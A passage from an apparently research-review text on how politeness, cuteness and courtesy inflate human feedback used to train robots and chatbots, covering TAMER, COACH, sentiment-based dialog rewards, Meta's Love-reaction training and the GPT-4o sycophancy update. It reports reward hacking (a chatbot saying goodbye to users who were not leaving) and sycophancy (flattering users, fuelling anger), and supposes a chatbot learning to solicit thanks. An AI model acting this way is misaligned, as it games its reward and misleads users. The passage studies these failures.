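One generous participant can outweigh several strict ones in the average ratio, because someone who praises eight times and criticises once scores 8, while someone who does the opposite scores 0.125. The standard deviation for the cute robot was 2.26, almost as large as the average, which suggests that a few people had very high ratios. Praise as a share of all key presses would have been a more stable measure.

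Having each person judge both robots mostly cancels out differences in how generous people usually are. This helps because *CHARM* (2025) found that trainers' personal characteristics were clearly correlated with the feedback values they gave. But seeing both faces also sharpened the contrast between them. When seen first, the cute face scored 3.71 for cuteness and the plain one 3.14, a gap of 0.57. When seen second, they scored 4.29 and 2.43, a gap of 1.86.

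Participants also rated each robot's cuteness before giving it any feedback, so they could easily have guessed what the study was about. The Stanford students each saw only one condition, and none of them guessed the purpose of their study. Comparing only the first robot each person saw would reduce this problem but would leave just seven people per group.

It is also unclear which face caused the difference, because the study had no faceless robot for comparison. The cute face may have attracted extra praise, or the plain one may have put people off. Several participants described the plain robot's stare as blank or unsettling. The gripper also added some noise, because it stopped working on the second day and worked again only for the last three participants. People liked the robot less while its gripper was broken, though the feedback ratios showed a similar pattern.

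Even if a larger study confirmed the effect, politeness might not be the cause. Many participants seemed to empathise with both robots, and one said that the robot "is trying his best", which sounds more like sympathy for a struggling beginner than good manners. But for training, the cause matters less than whether the extra praise goes equally to good and bad actions, which the published ratios don't show.

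### Cute, humanlike and expressive robots

No larger study appears to have varied a robot's cuteness and measured the feedback people gave while teaching it. The evidence on how cuteness makes people feel is much stronger. In *The 'Aww' Factor*, Perugia, Ankersmit and colleagues (2026) had 156 people rate pictures of 251 robots for cuteness and for the emotions they aroused. Another 152 people rated how much they would like to care for, help or protect the robots. Cuter robots aroused more positive emotions (a correlation of 0.94) and a stronger wish to look after them (0.77).

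Cuteness had almost no correlation with how humanlike a robot looked (−0.10), so the earlier experiments with humanlike robots and animated faces are weak evidence about cute ones. People also agreed little on which robots were cute, even though the average ratings were reliable. A cute design might therefore inflate one owner's feedback but not another's.

People can care about a robot without being lenient with it. *Why a friendlier robot loses your trust faster when It messes up* (Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 50 young men talked and made decisions with the robot Pepper, which sometimes interrupted them or pushed illogical suggestions. For some participants Pepper gestured, nodded and made eye contact, and for others it stayed still. Despite the title, mistakes reduced trust in both versions. But when the expressive Pepper made mistakes, participants'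 levels of the hormone oxytocin rose, and those with higher levels trusted it less. Ayaz and colleagues think that people treat an expressive robot's mistake as a social offence and a still robot's mistake as a malfunction. If so, a lively robot could get harsher feedback for some errors. However, the experiment did not test cuteness or measure reward.

People may also rate a robot's mistakes more favourably when they have made a mistake themselves, as Yuasa and Miyata found. Georgiou and colleagues' data don't show the same pattern. Their participants attempted each card puzzle before the robot did, and rated the robot 5.55 on average after failing the puzzle themselves and 5.43 after solving it in under 30 seconds.

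A robot's appearance seems to affect the form of feedback more clearly than its generosity. In *Users' Interaction with a Pet-Robot and a Humanoid* (Austermann, Yamada and colleagues, 2010), 16 employees of a Honda research institute each taught household commands to one of two robots. Personal remarks such as "thank you" made up 53% of spoken feedback to the humanoid and 25% to the dog-shaped robot. People were more likely to tell the dog "well done". Five of the dog's six trainers also rewarded it by touch, compared with one of the humanoid's ten. A program that counted only thanks as reward would have learned less from the dog's trainers, even if they were just as pleased.

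A more recent comparison, *Does the Appearance of Autonomous Conversational Robots Affect User Spoken Behaviors* (2025), also concerned how people talk. Its 42 participants spoke more fluently and in more complex sentences to a humanlike android than to a plainer robot. The study did not measure praise or blame.

### Turning some praise into blame

Eggers and colleagues also modified TAMER, which picks the action it expects the trainer to reward most. Their version, Stochastic TAMER, works in three steps:

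1. It keeps a score for the trainer by comparing each piece of feedback with the task's own reward for that action. Praise for a poor action lowers the score.
2. If the score falls below a set threshold, it starts turning praise into blame at random, with probability p.
3. If the score stays below the threshold, it gradually raises p.

They tried it in Wumpus World, a simulated grid where a robot must reach treasure while avoiding holes and a monster. They gave three levels of positive feedback. At the two lower levels, they presumably gave it regardless of merit, since a good player would deserve praise for almost every move. With 50% positive feedback, Stochastic TAMER did better than the original TAMER and earned a positive total from the task by its sixth attempt. With 66.67%, the original never scored above −18, while Stochastic TAMER did better but was still below zero after ten attempts.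 With ideal feedback, the two performed identically, as they should if the correction never switches on.

This test is very small and did not use the 14 participants' feedback. A level of 66.67% means two praises for every criticism, a ratio between the averages for the plain and the cute robot. Both versions performed poorly at that level, so the correction might not be enough for real trainers.

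The correction also removes deserved praise along with undeserved praise. Suppose a trainer praises every right action and, out of kindness, half of the wrong ones. If the program turns half of all praise into blame, 50% of right actions and 25% of wrong ones still get praise. Kindness had already reduced the gap between the two rates from 100 percentage points to 50, and the correction reduces it to 25. The method probably helps for another reason. Blame makes the program less likely to repeat familiar moves, so it tries others.

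The bigger difficulty is that the first step needs a trustworthy task reward. A program with such a reward can already identify undeserved praise, so it could reverse only that praise or learn from the task reward directly. Designers usually use human feedback because they have no such reward. Metz and colleagues point out that defining a valid reward is often as hard as solving the problem, and that a true reward may not exist where people judge by taste.

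A designer could avoid part of this difficulty by using known ideal rewards only in a training task. *Training People to Reward Robots* (2025) describes an interface that shows people the reward they have just given beside the ideal one, so that they learn to grade more accurately. It is unclear whether people trained this way would stay strict with a cute robot.

### Reading feedback as a comparison

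COACH, the method introduced in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, needs no task reward. It treats feedback as a judgement of whether an action was better or worse than the learner's current behaviour. The name stands for "Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans", and the quantity it expects from the trainer is called the advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q(s, a) is the long-run value of taking action a in situation s and then carrying on as before, and V(s) is the value of carrying on without that change. A mediocre action therefore deserves praise when a bad learner takes it and blame when a good one does. As a good action becomes a habit, its advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s), falls towards zero, so the trainer can stop praising it.

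The experiment with virtual dogs supports the general idea but not the exact formula. On a scale from −50 to 50, people gave the same first step an average of 9.8 if the dog had been bad and −10.8 if it had been good. The formula predicts about zero for a dog that had been "alright" and repeated itself, but these trainers were stricter and gave it −18.3.

COACH can tolerate such a mismatch if it is the same for every action. After each piece of feedback f, it changes the program's settings θ by

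Δθ = α · f · ∇π(a|s) / π(a|s)

Here π(a|s) is the probability of choosing action a in situation s, ∇π(a|s) shows how that probability changes with the settings, and α sets the size of the change. If a trainer adds a constant b to every signal, the average effect of the addition is

Σₐ π(a|s) · b · ∇π(a|s) / π(a|s) = b · ∇ Σₐ π(a|s) = b · ∇1 = 0

The probabilities of the actions add up to 1, so no change in the settings can raise them all at once. Suppose a robot turns left 80% of the time and right 20%, and its only setting is the probability of turning left. A bonus of 1 pushes that probability up by 1/0.8 = 1.25 units after each left turn and down by 1/0.2 = 5 units after each right turn. The average push is 0.8 × 1.25 − 0.2 × 5 = 0.

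The bonus still cancels if it differs between situations, as long as it is the same for every action within each one. A constant bonus can lead a program that adds up rewards to delay, but COACH treats each signal as a complete evaluation of the action, including its later consequences. The bonus cancels only on average, so a large one still adds noise in a short training session.

### When the bonus doesn't cancel

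Trainers who stay silent instead of criticizing mistakes break the rule, because how much they inflate their feedback depends on the action. COACH makes no change when it receives no feedback. If right actions deserve 1 and wrong ones −1, silence after mistakes shrinks the difference from 2 to 1, so the program still moves in the right direction on average, but half as fast. It also learns only when the robot does something right, which may be rare at first. If the trainer stays silent after every mistake, the program can't distinguish a clumsy movement from a dangerous one.

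Outright praise for mistakes can do more damage. If an endearing mistake gets more praise than a dull but correct movement, COACH will learn the mistake. A cute face could have either kind of effect. With only two keys, participants could not add a small bonus to every signal, so they could be lenient only by praising more or blaming less.

The effect of a constant bonus also depends on the details of the program. The researchers tested COACH on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot that chose an action every 33 milliseconds. This version of the program changed its preference for each action directly instead of following the formula above. Under that rule, a constant bonus strengthens whatever the robot already does most. In the example with left and right turns, the preference for left would gain 0.8b per step on average and the preference for right only 0.2b.

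The TurtleBot version also spread each signal over earlier actions, so that late feedback could apply to the decisions that prompted it. In a task that ends, this can again reward delay, because an action that prolongs the attempt is followed by more signals and gets a share of the bonus in each.

Neither problem appeared in the demonstration. Using COACH, the robot learned five behaviours, such as following a ball, in less than two minutes each, while with TAMER it learned only the three simpler ones. But the trainer was one of the researchers, who deliberately varied the strength of the feedback and reduced it as the robot improved. The demonstration therefore shows what COACH can do with a skilled trainer, but doesn't test it with someone who feels sorry for the robot.

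## Chatbots rewarded for the tone of users' replies

People who train a simulated dog or a robot arm know that they are giving feedback, but most people who use a chatbot are just having a conversation, and many never rate an answer. They usually write another message, though, and a program can turn the tone of that message into reward. This yields far more feedback than asking for ratings does. The risk is that polite people also reply warmly to poor answers.

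### Turning a reply into a number

Designers can score a user's next message in several ways, and each score can rise for reasons unrelated to the quality of the answer.

| What the program looks for | How it computes the score | What else can raise the score |
|---|---|---|
| Positive sentiment | Predicts the emotion behind the message | The user's own good news, or a returned compliment |
| Laughter | Counts strings such as "ha" and "lol" | A silly mistake by the chatbot |
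| Length | Counts the words in the reply or the turns in the conversation | Having to explain the request again |
| Thanks | Searches for set phrases, or has a language model label the message | Habit, or a polite goodbye |

People using a rating scale are at least asked for a judgement. Someone who types "thanks!" hasn't picked a number, so there is no exact private verdict q to subtract from the score. Researchers can test whether the score rises when the answers get better, and whether it also rises when only the manners change.

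### A sentiment score made from emojis

Jaques, Shen and colleagues (2020) made an early attempt to train chatbots this way in *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning*. They put more than 40 chatbots online and collected about 45,000 pairs of user messages and chatbot responses. They removed profanities from the data so that the bots wouldn't learn them, but this may also have removed some of the angriest feedback.

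To score sentiment, they used DeepMoji, a model trained on tweets to predict which emojis go with a piece of text. For each message, it gives a probability p for each of 64 emojis. The researchers gave every emoji a weight w, higher for happy emojis than for unhappy ones, and added up the results:

sentiment = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w₆₄p₆₄

If the happy emojis had a weight of 1 and the unhappy ones −1, a message with a 0.7 probability for the happy group and 0.3 for the unhappy group would score 0.4. The score reflects the mood of the message, whatever caused it.

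Users could also vote individual responses up or down. Jaques and colleagues compared 30 possible rewards with these votes and kept those that were higher for upvoted responses. Users' sentiment and laughter met this criterion, but conversation length did not. In the combined reward, users' sentiment and laughter each had a weight of 10%. The rest came from the bot's behaviour, such as asking questions, sounding positive and avoiding repetition.

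The votes are an imperfect check because users cast them while still talking to the bot. Someone who writes a kind reply out of politeness may vote favorably for the same reason, so the vote and the reply can agree even if the answer was bad.

The researchers trained new bots on the stored conversations, without further contact with users. A bot that only maximised reward soon went wrong. When it earned reward for asking questions, it asked nothing else, in sentences of the maximum length. To prevent this, they changed what the bot earned for each word to

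r/c + log p(word) − log π(word)

Here r is the reward, p is the probability the original language model gives the word, π is the probability the trained bot gives it, and c sets the balance between reward and ordinary language. If the bot uses a word much more often than the original model would, the two logarithms add up to a penalty. The reward for a cheerful phrase must therefore be large enough to offset the penalty for using it more often.

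### Warmer replies and lower ratings

Eighty people then chatted with the bots and rated them on five seven-point scales, including quality, fluency and empathy. The table gives the total of the five ratings. The other two columns are standardised, so zero is average.

| Chatbot | Total rating (out of 35) | Votes | Positive responses from users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, with no reward training | 16.0 | 0.27 | −0.04 |
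| New method, first version | 12.2 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| New method, second version | 11.3 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| Earlier method for stored data | 10.2 | −0.07 | −0.20 |
| Ordinary Q-learning | 8.7 | −0.16 | 0.01 |

The new method did significantly better than the other two ways of learning from stored conversations. But people preferred the original bot, which had learned nothing from users' reactions. The bot that drew the most positive responses had a total rating almost five points below the original's.

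Jaques and colleagues blame repetition. They think the trained bots, with so little data, kept returning to the few kinds of conversation that had earned high rewards. In a second set of experiments with a different original bot, the trained bots again got lower ratings, but users' responses were hardly any warmer than before.

The bots' language also became more polite, cheerful and supportive. To measure this, the researchers counted phrases such as "no worries", "you'll be fine" and "you are beautiful". They chose the phrases after noticing the change, so the counts are not an independent test of it. Some of the cheerfulness was also by design, because the combined reward directly rewarded the bot for sounding positive. A bot rewarded only for users' laughter provides better evidence, because it became extremely supportive and cheerful compared with the other bots without any direct reward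 for being nice.

In one sample conversation, a user asks what's up, and the bot replies by wishing the user a great day. The user thanks it and calls this "very sweet". The user's reply would score well on sentiment even though the bot ignored the question.

Among the eight bots that each had a single reward, the one rewarded for its own positive sentiment drew the most positive responses from users (0.14) but had the lowest total rating (12.1). Users apparently matched its cheerful tone and then rated it poorly. The differences between these bots are uncertain, with about 40 ratings for each, but this is the pattern to expect if users were replying positively out of politeness.

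Rewarding users' sentiment directly worked about as well as rewarding their votes, with totals of 14.4 and 14.5. In the second set of experiments, rewarding sentiment did better (15.4 against 13.0). Jaques and colleagues think people voted too rarely to provide a good training signal. Every reply, by contrast, supplies some sentiment to train on.

### Thanks and complaints in chat logs

Researchers have more recently looked for feedback in large collections of real conversations. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, started with 300 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chats with 25 language models. After excluding non-English and offensive conversations, they found 101 pieces of feedback, only 9 of them positive. They then had a language model label feedback in the whole collection, and negative labels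 outnumbered positive ones by about 15 to 1. The labels were rough, since fewer than half of the passages the model picked out matched the researchers' own annotations.

*WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to label messages in WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT. GPT-4 labelled 27,711 messages as dissatisfied and 8,186 as satisfied, a ratio of about 3.4 to 1. In a sample that people checked by hand, GPT-4 had found about 73% of the satisfied messages but only 48% of the dissatisfied ones. If that sample is typical, the true ratio is closer to 6 to 1. Praise made up 30% of the reasons annotators gave for labelling a message as satisfied, and thanks another 20%. On these figures, people thanked the chatbot in well under 1% of messages.

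The people who trained virtual dogs and robots mostly gave more praise than blame. But they had agreed to teach a program, while chatbot users want an answer. Don-Yehiya and colleagues point out that correcting the model may get the user a better answer, whereas thanking it has little practical use. A satisfied user can just leave, so silence probably means something different with chatbots than in the dog-and-rat task, where it often signalled disapproval.

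The researchers also counted mild responses as negative. Of the 101 pieces of feedback in the first study, 37 repeated or rephrased a request, 24 asked for clarification, and only 31 told the model it was wrong. In WildFeedback, requests for revision made up half of the dissatisfaction, while open annoyance or other explicitly negative feedback made up about 10%.

Polite corrections are a problem for any reward based on tone. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks, "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" The wording is polite, but the chatbot has left something out. A sentiment score would probably treat the message as neutral, while a program that analysed its content could recognise a complaint. Tone-based reward can therefore be inflated even if people rarely say thank you, because polite corrections reduce it little or not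 at all.

### What people praise

Praise could still be useful if it reliably followed good answers. Liu and colleagues examined this indirectly by scoring the quality of requests that came before praise, requests that came before complaints, and random requests. In the LMSYS data, requests that led to praise had the lowest average quality, 0.18 against 0.31 for random ones. Many came from people trying to make the model break its rules, who praised it to encourage further harmful answers. In WildChat, requests that led to praise scored slightly higher than random ones (0.33 against 0.31).

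These scores measure the requests, not the answers. The program that found the praise was also unreliable. When the researchers tested it on fully annotated conversations, only about a quarter of the messages it labelled positive were actually positive. The averages are therefore weak evidence, but the researchers also read some of the conversations and found users praising models for complying with improper requests. Like some of the rewards for Sophie, this praise was partly an instruction about what to do next.

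Conversely, users often react negatively when a chatbot correctly refuses a request, according to *WildReward* (2026), which describes a reward model trained on chat logs. Liu and colleagues found that refusals made up less than 3% of responses and were about as common before praise as before complaints. Learning from users' reactions might therefore do little damage on average but still weaken a chatbot's refusals where they matter most.

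Researchers disagree about which replies count as positive feedback. *WildReward* includes relevant follow-up questions, which it treats as a sign of engagement. Don-Yehiya and colleagues count requests for clarification as negative, because the user expected the information in the previous answer. The same question could therefore raise a chatbot's reward under one scheme and lower it under the other. A chatbot rewarded for follow-up questions could also benefit from leaving out information.

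*WildReward* also had too little praise to work with, so it counted some ambiguous reactions as positive if the user had praised a nearby answer on the same topic. This added about 12,310 examples and enlarged the positive set by 29%. A user who sincerely praises one answer may well have liked the one before it, but if the praise was only polite, this method extends the inflation to answers the user never praised.

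### Training on thanks

Don-Yehiya and colleagues trained three language models on about 8,000 answers that had received positive feedback. A human judge preferred the trained models to the originals in 69% to 81.5% of comparisons. However, the originals had not been trained to chat, so training on almost any decent conversations might have improved them.

To check this, the researchers trained the largest model on the same number of randomly chosen chats. Three automated judges preferred this model to the original in 64%, 68% and 75% of comparisons, compared with 70%, 72% and 78% for the model trained on answers that users had praised. Selecting praised answers therefore added only three to six percentage points. Adding complaints to the training data added another one to four.

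Liu and colleagues had less success with a similar method, which makes praised answers more likely and criticised ones less likely. They trained two models and tested them on MT-Bench, a set of fairly short questions, and WildBench, a harder set from real users.

| Model and test | Before training | Trained on LMSYS feedback | Trained on WildChat feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, MT-Bench | 6.09 | 6.09 | 6.15 |
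| Vicuna, WildBench | 26.0 | 21.3 | 24.3 |
| Mistral, MT-Bench | 3.09 | 3.88 | 5.08 |
| Mistral, WildBench | −19.0 | −18.8 | 11.7 |

Vicuna, which was already a chatbot, gained almost nothing and did worse on the harder test. Mistral started from much lower scores and improved, especially with the WildChat data. This fits the idea that much of the benefit comes from training on good conversations, whether or not users praised them.

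Complaints seem more useful because they can explain what went wrong. Shi and colleagues had GPT-4 work out what dissatisfied users wanted and write better answers. After training on these answers, the small model Phi 3 won 34.9% of comparisons on the benchmark AlpacaEval 2, up from 24.3%. Most of that gain probably came from copying GPT-4, since training on GPT-4's answers to prompts from another dataset raised its win rate to 32.5%.

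Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, tested whether seeing users' complaints helps models improve their answers without further training. They asked models to improve answers that real users had complained about, and included the complaint in half of the attempts. A larger model fixed the problem 89% of the time with the complaint and 70% without it. A smaller model fixed it 53% of the time with the complaint and 26% without it. The exact percentages are uncertain because the results of the program used to check the fixes agreed only weakly with human judgments on these real conversations.

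They also argue that earlier studies underestimated user feedback because they relied on automated judges. When only the larger model's attempt with the complaint had fixed the problem, the judge preferred that attempt just 34% of the time. The same weakness could have affected the benchmarks that Liu and colleagues used. But this argument doesn't show that thanks are a useful training signal, because the 2026 study left out positive feedback. A model can learn what to change from "You used the wrong date", but "thank you" doesn't identify which part of the answer was good.

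### Why people say please and thank you

Companies seldom publish their users' conversations, so it is hard to tell how common politeness is overall. The users in the public collections are also unusual. Many people in the LMSYS data were testing models against each other, and WildChat gave people free access in return for their logs.

People give various reasons for being polite to chatbots. One user interviewed for Scientific American's *Please Be Polite to ChatGPT* says "please" to mark the message as a request and so help the model respond, but says "thank you" because of a well-mannered upbringing in Michigan. ChatGPT users answering a question on Reddit in 2024 gave reasons ranging from simple niceness to fear of an AI takeover, according to an article reposted on Magzter.

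Users may be polite to a chatbot even when its answer is bad. Someone raised to say thank you may do so after every answer, so rewarding thanks would add roughly the same bonus to all of them. "Please" is even less informative, since it comes with the next request, which may be a correction. A program that rewarded all polite words could therefore reward a chatbot for mistakes that users politely ask it to fix.

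Lima and Morisseau (2025) argue in *Can chatbots teach us how to behave?* that some people insult AI assistants playfully or to let off steam. They cite a study in which users were far more abusive to an older chatbot than people usually are to each other. When a program sets the reward by scoring sentiment, a joking insult lowers it even if the user is enjoying the conversation, so tone can understate satisfaction as well as exaggerate it.

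### A suggested thank-you

Thanking a chatbot may also change how people judge the answer it just gave them. *Is It Good to Say "Thank You" to ChatGPT?* describes an experiment with Thank-You Chat, a chat program that offers users ready-made replies. Depending on the condition, the program suggested a reply that thanked the chatbot, a reply that only acknowledged the answer, or no reply.

When participants used the grateful replies, they reported that the chatbot had followed their instructions and made an effort. They also became more willing to use chatbots often. They thanked the chatbot after it had answered, so the thanks could not have improved that answer. People may infer from their own thanks that they were pleased, or may want their rating to match what they just wrote.

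The acknowledgement condition is a useful control because it separates the effect of gratitude from the effect of pressing any suggested reply. But participants chose whether to send the suggestion, and those who sent thanks may already have liked the answer more. Comparing everyone who saw each suggestion would be safer than comparing only those who used it. The result also needs to be replicated before designers rely on it.

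If it holds, an interface that suggests thanks can inflate feedback twice. It can raise the reward, because people who would have typed nothing now send a grateful message with one tap, and it can also raise any rating they give afterwards. In the notation r = v + p + b, the tap is mostly b, while a sincere change of opinion about the answer belongs in p.

Suppose a chatbot is rewarded when users thank it, which they do after 8% of good answers and 2% of bad ones. A thank-you is four times as likely after a good answer as after a bad one. If a suggested reply raises both rates by 30 percentage points, to 38% and 32%, a thank-you is only about 1.2 times as likely after a good answer as after a bad one. The gap is still six points, so a program could in principle learn the difference, but it would need almost five times as many conversations to measure the gap equally well.

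A suggested thank-you reply distorts feedback more when some versions of a chatbot show it more often than others. Those versions will collect more thanks and could win a comparison with a better version. A chatbot that controls its own suggested replies could learn to suggest thanks whenever possible. Even without suggested replies, it could learn to end its answers with a friendly line that invites thanks.

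Checking the reward against users' ratings might not reveal the problem, because the suggested reply "thank you" raises both. Designers who compared the two, as Jaques and colleagues compared sentiment with votes, could find that grateful messages go with high ratings and conclude that thanks measure quality. A safer test would show the suggestion to a random half of users and compare thanks and ratings between the halves. Designers could also leave suggested replies out of the training data, which would protect the reward but not the ratings people give after tapping "thank you".

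## A chatbot trained on Love reactions

A program that learns from thanks first has to find them in users' messages. The emoji reactions that many chat apps let people attach to a reply are easier to count. In 2025, researchers at Meta trained a chatbot on one of these, a heart called a Love reaction. Users gave the chatbot more hearts, but it also began saying goodbye to people who weren't leaving.

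### From hearts to a reward model

Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold a reply to give it a heart, and they do this for about one reply in a thousand. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* uses hearts because they are clearly positive and Meta AI has enough users to collect plenty of them. People who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be using the chatbot in the second week. For every ten-percentage-point increase in the rate of hearts, the odds of staying rose by 8%, compared with 5% for thumbs-ups.

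Ten percentage points is about 100 times the average Love reaction rate of 0.1%. The most successful version of the trained chatbot raised the rate to about 0.128%. By this estimate, that increase would improve the odds of staying by only about 0.02%. People who already like the chatbot may both give Love reactions and come back, so the correlation doesn't show that earning more reactions makes people stay.

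The researchers collected a million replies, each with up to ten earlier turns of the conversation, and chose them so that users had given a heart to 10%. They labelled those replies 1 and the rest 0. They then trained a language model with eight billion parameters to predict the label, and used its estimate, P[Love], as the reward. Given two replies, one with a heart and one without, the model scored the one with a heart higher 85% of the time.

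P[Love] also predicted how users would react to whole chatbots. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the average score had a correlation of 0.95 (95% interval about 0.80 to 0.99) with the change in hearts when real users tried them. But the researchers had not trained those versions to earn hearts, and a score that predicts well in that case can fail once researchers train a chatbot to raise it.

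Every reply without a heart got a label of 0, whether the user hated it or liked it and moved on. These were 99.9% of replies, and a missing heart usually means very little. The program therefore learned more about which occasions attract hearts than about which replies are good. The researchers found it poor at telling factual replies from non-factual ones, and it sometimes marked down appropriate refusals. Filtering the training data barely helped with refusals, so they relied on a separate safety reward.

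### Three rewards and a live test

The chatbot was a version of Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters. It trained on P[Love] along with a helpfulness reward and a safety reward, both based on comparisons by expert annotators. Each reward had its own set of prompts. The chatbot wrote four replies to a prompt, the reward model picked the best one, and training made replies like it more likely. A penalty kept the chatbot from drifting too far from its original behaviour.

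The researchers made three versions, all with a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety. They randomly assigned each user to one version, and each version received at least a million prompts. In the table, the helpfulness and safety results come from fixed sets of test prompts, and the change in hearts comes from the live test.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on Love | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
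| Change in rate of hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average P[Love] | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Refusals of acceptable requests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

P[Love] rose by 18% and 33%, fairly close to the actual increases in hearts. The reward model therefore still predicted hearts fairly well after training, and the problem was mostly with what users give hearts to.

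Per million prompts, the increases amount to about 1,000, 1,097 and 1,280 hearts. The published significance tests treat every prompt as independent, although one user may send many prompts and give many hearts. If this clustering raised the variance by only 17%, the moderate version's gain would no longer be significant. The aggressive version's gain is much less likely to lose significance for this reason.

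Helpfulness fell in both trained chatbots, and safety violations rose by more than a percentage point, although the paper's summary says that the chatbots maintained helpfulness and safety. The most visible change was in tone. Replies became more cheerful and had more exclamation marks, while their average length changed by no more than 2%. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

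### Learning to say goodbye

The aggressive version said "bye" almost four times as often as the baseline. In one example, a user greeted the chatbot and it replied that it had been nice chatting. In another, a user typed gibberish several times and the chatbot said goodbye each time. Both Love-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, such as "How can I help you further?"

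The researchers call this reward hacking, which means raising the reward without doing the job better. They report seeing it only in the aggressive version. But the moderate version's rate of "bye" nearly tripled, and it too asked half as many follow-up questions, so the milder weight reduced the problem without removing it.

The habit came from the training data, in which users often gave hearts as a closing gesture and replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to get one. But the word itself can account for little of the gain. If replies with "bye" always got hearts at twice the average rate, raising their share from 0.72% to 2.8% would increase hearts by about 2%, not 28%. The cheerful tone, or farewells that don't use the word, probably contributed more.

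Part of the gain could also come from measuring hearts per prompt, because a chatbot that ends conversations early can raise its rate without receiving more hearts. A conversation with ten prompts and one heart has a rate of 10%, and the same conversation cut to eight prompts has a rate of 12.5%. If the number of hearts stayed the same, conversations would have to be 22% shorter to produce the whole 28% gain. Counting hearts per user would avoid the problem.

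The chatbot earned its reward one reply at a time, so the reward did not discourage it from saying goodbye early, even if the user then left and gave no more hearts. The robots that added up praise in Knox and Stone's maze, by contrast, had an incentive to keep going and never finish.

### Were the hearts courtesy?

The chatbot trained to earn hearts copied the kind of reply that had attracted them, but the experiment doesn't show why people had given hearts to those replies. Courtesy is a natural guess, since people usually return a friendly farewell from another person, and a heart is an easy way to do so.

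Satisfied users could produce the same pattern. They may wait until the end to give one heart for the whole conversation, and so put it on the farewell. People who got bad answers may also leave without a goodbye, so the users who see a farewell are mostly satisfied ones. Some users may simply enjoy kind words. In the notation r = v + p + b, the first two explanations concern v, the judgement a user would reach without any flattery, the third concerns p, the pleasure, and only courtesy belongs in b.

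The rarity of hearts is evidence against a strong habit of courtesy. Even at twice the average rate, only about one "bye" in 500 gets a heart. But pressing and holding a message takes some effort, and polite users may say goodbye in words instead. A reward model can also learn from a small difference in rates, so even rare courtesy could have shaped the training.

An experiment could separate these explanations by adding a farewell to a random half of final replies and having an independent service ask users how much they liked the conversation. If farewells increased hearts but not ratings, courtesy would be the most likely cause. If they increased both, users probably enjoyed the farewells. If hearts came mainly after good help, with or without a farewell, that would suggest delayed approval.

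### Making helpfulness a condition

In practice, the researchers limited the damage by trying different weights and judging that the moderate version struck the better balance. For future work they suggest making helpfulness a condition for earning any Love reward. One way to write this is

choose the reply y with the highest P[Love](y), provided that H(y) ≥ τ

Here H(y) is the helpfulness score and τ is the minimum a reply must reach. Suppose a user says hello, and the chatbot drafts two replies. A greeting that offers help scores 1.5 for helpfulness and 0.02 for P[Love], while a warm farewell scores 0.3 and 0.05. If the chatbot chose by P[Love] alone, it would send the farewell. With τ set at 1, only the greeting qualifies. If the user had just said goodnight, the farewell would be sensible and could reach τ.

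The original training lacked this check because each reward applied only to its own prompts. Replies to Love prompts were scored only on P[Love]. Helpfulness had a larger weight, but only in other conversations.

The proposal should stop pointless goodbyes, but the researchers haven't tested it. It would do less to prevent flattery. Among replies that are helpful enough, the chatbot would still learn to give the one most likely to get a Love reaction, and annotators may score a flattering reply as helpful.

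### Thumbs-ups and the GPT-4o update

OpenAI had a more public failure with user reactions in April 2025. It began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the company had seen that the model was too eager to please, and on Monday it started restoring the previous version. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time.

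According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The updated model flattered people, validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

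Before the release, some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no sycophancy test among its release checks, its other evaluations looked good, and the users who tried the model seemed to like it. The company released it based on those users' reactions and later called this the wrong decision. It promised to test for sycophancy and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the numbers looked good. In an earlier notice, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight.

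The company described its explanation as an early assessment and gave no figures for the effect of the thumbs ratings alone. The ratings may have been a small part of the problem. A thumbs-down can also be useful, since it usually means something went wrong.

In this episode the chatbot learned to please users, which is different from users being polite to it. Someone who gives a thumbs-up to "you're right to be angry" probably enjoyed hearing it and would say so on a paper form too. OpenAI's live tests also measured how people used the model and which of two replies they preferred. Good manners might produce an occasional thumbs-up, but they are unlikely to keep people using a product. In the notation above, most of the inflated reward was probably p rather than b, as in the experiments on flattering chatbots.

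Later data from another company fit this reading. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's chatbot Claude had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The share of thumbs-ups was higher than average among conversations that could distort a person's beliefs, value judgements or actions, for example by confirming a conspiracy theory or scripting messages to a partner.

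Ratings were still above average when users had apparently adopted a false belief, but well below average when they had acted on the chatbot's advice or judgement in ways that didn't reflect their own values. The conversations in this second group often contained signs of regret. People who expressed regret were willing to mark the chatbot down, which suggests that the high ratings elsewhere were mostly sincere. But users rated whole conversations, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more cautious reply.

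### Choosing between two answers

Hearts and thumbs are reactions to one reply. The more usual way to train a chatbot is to show someone two replies to the same prompt and ask which is better. Designers then fit the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns a difference in reward into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

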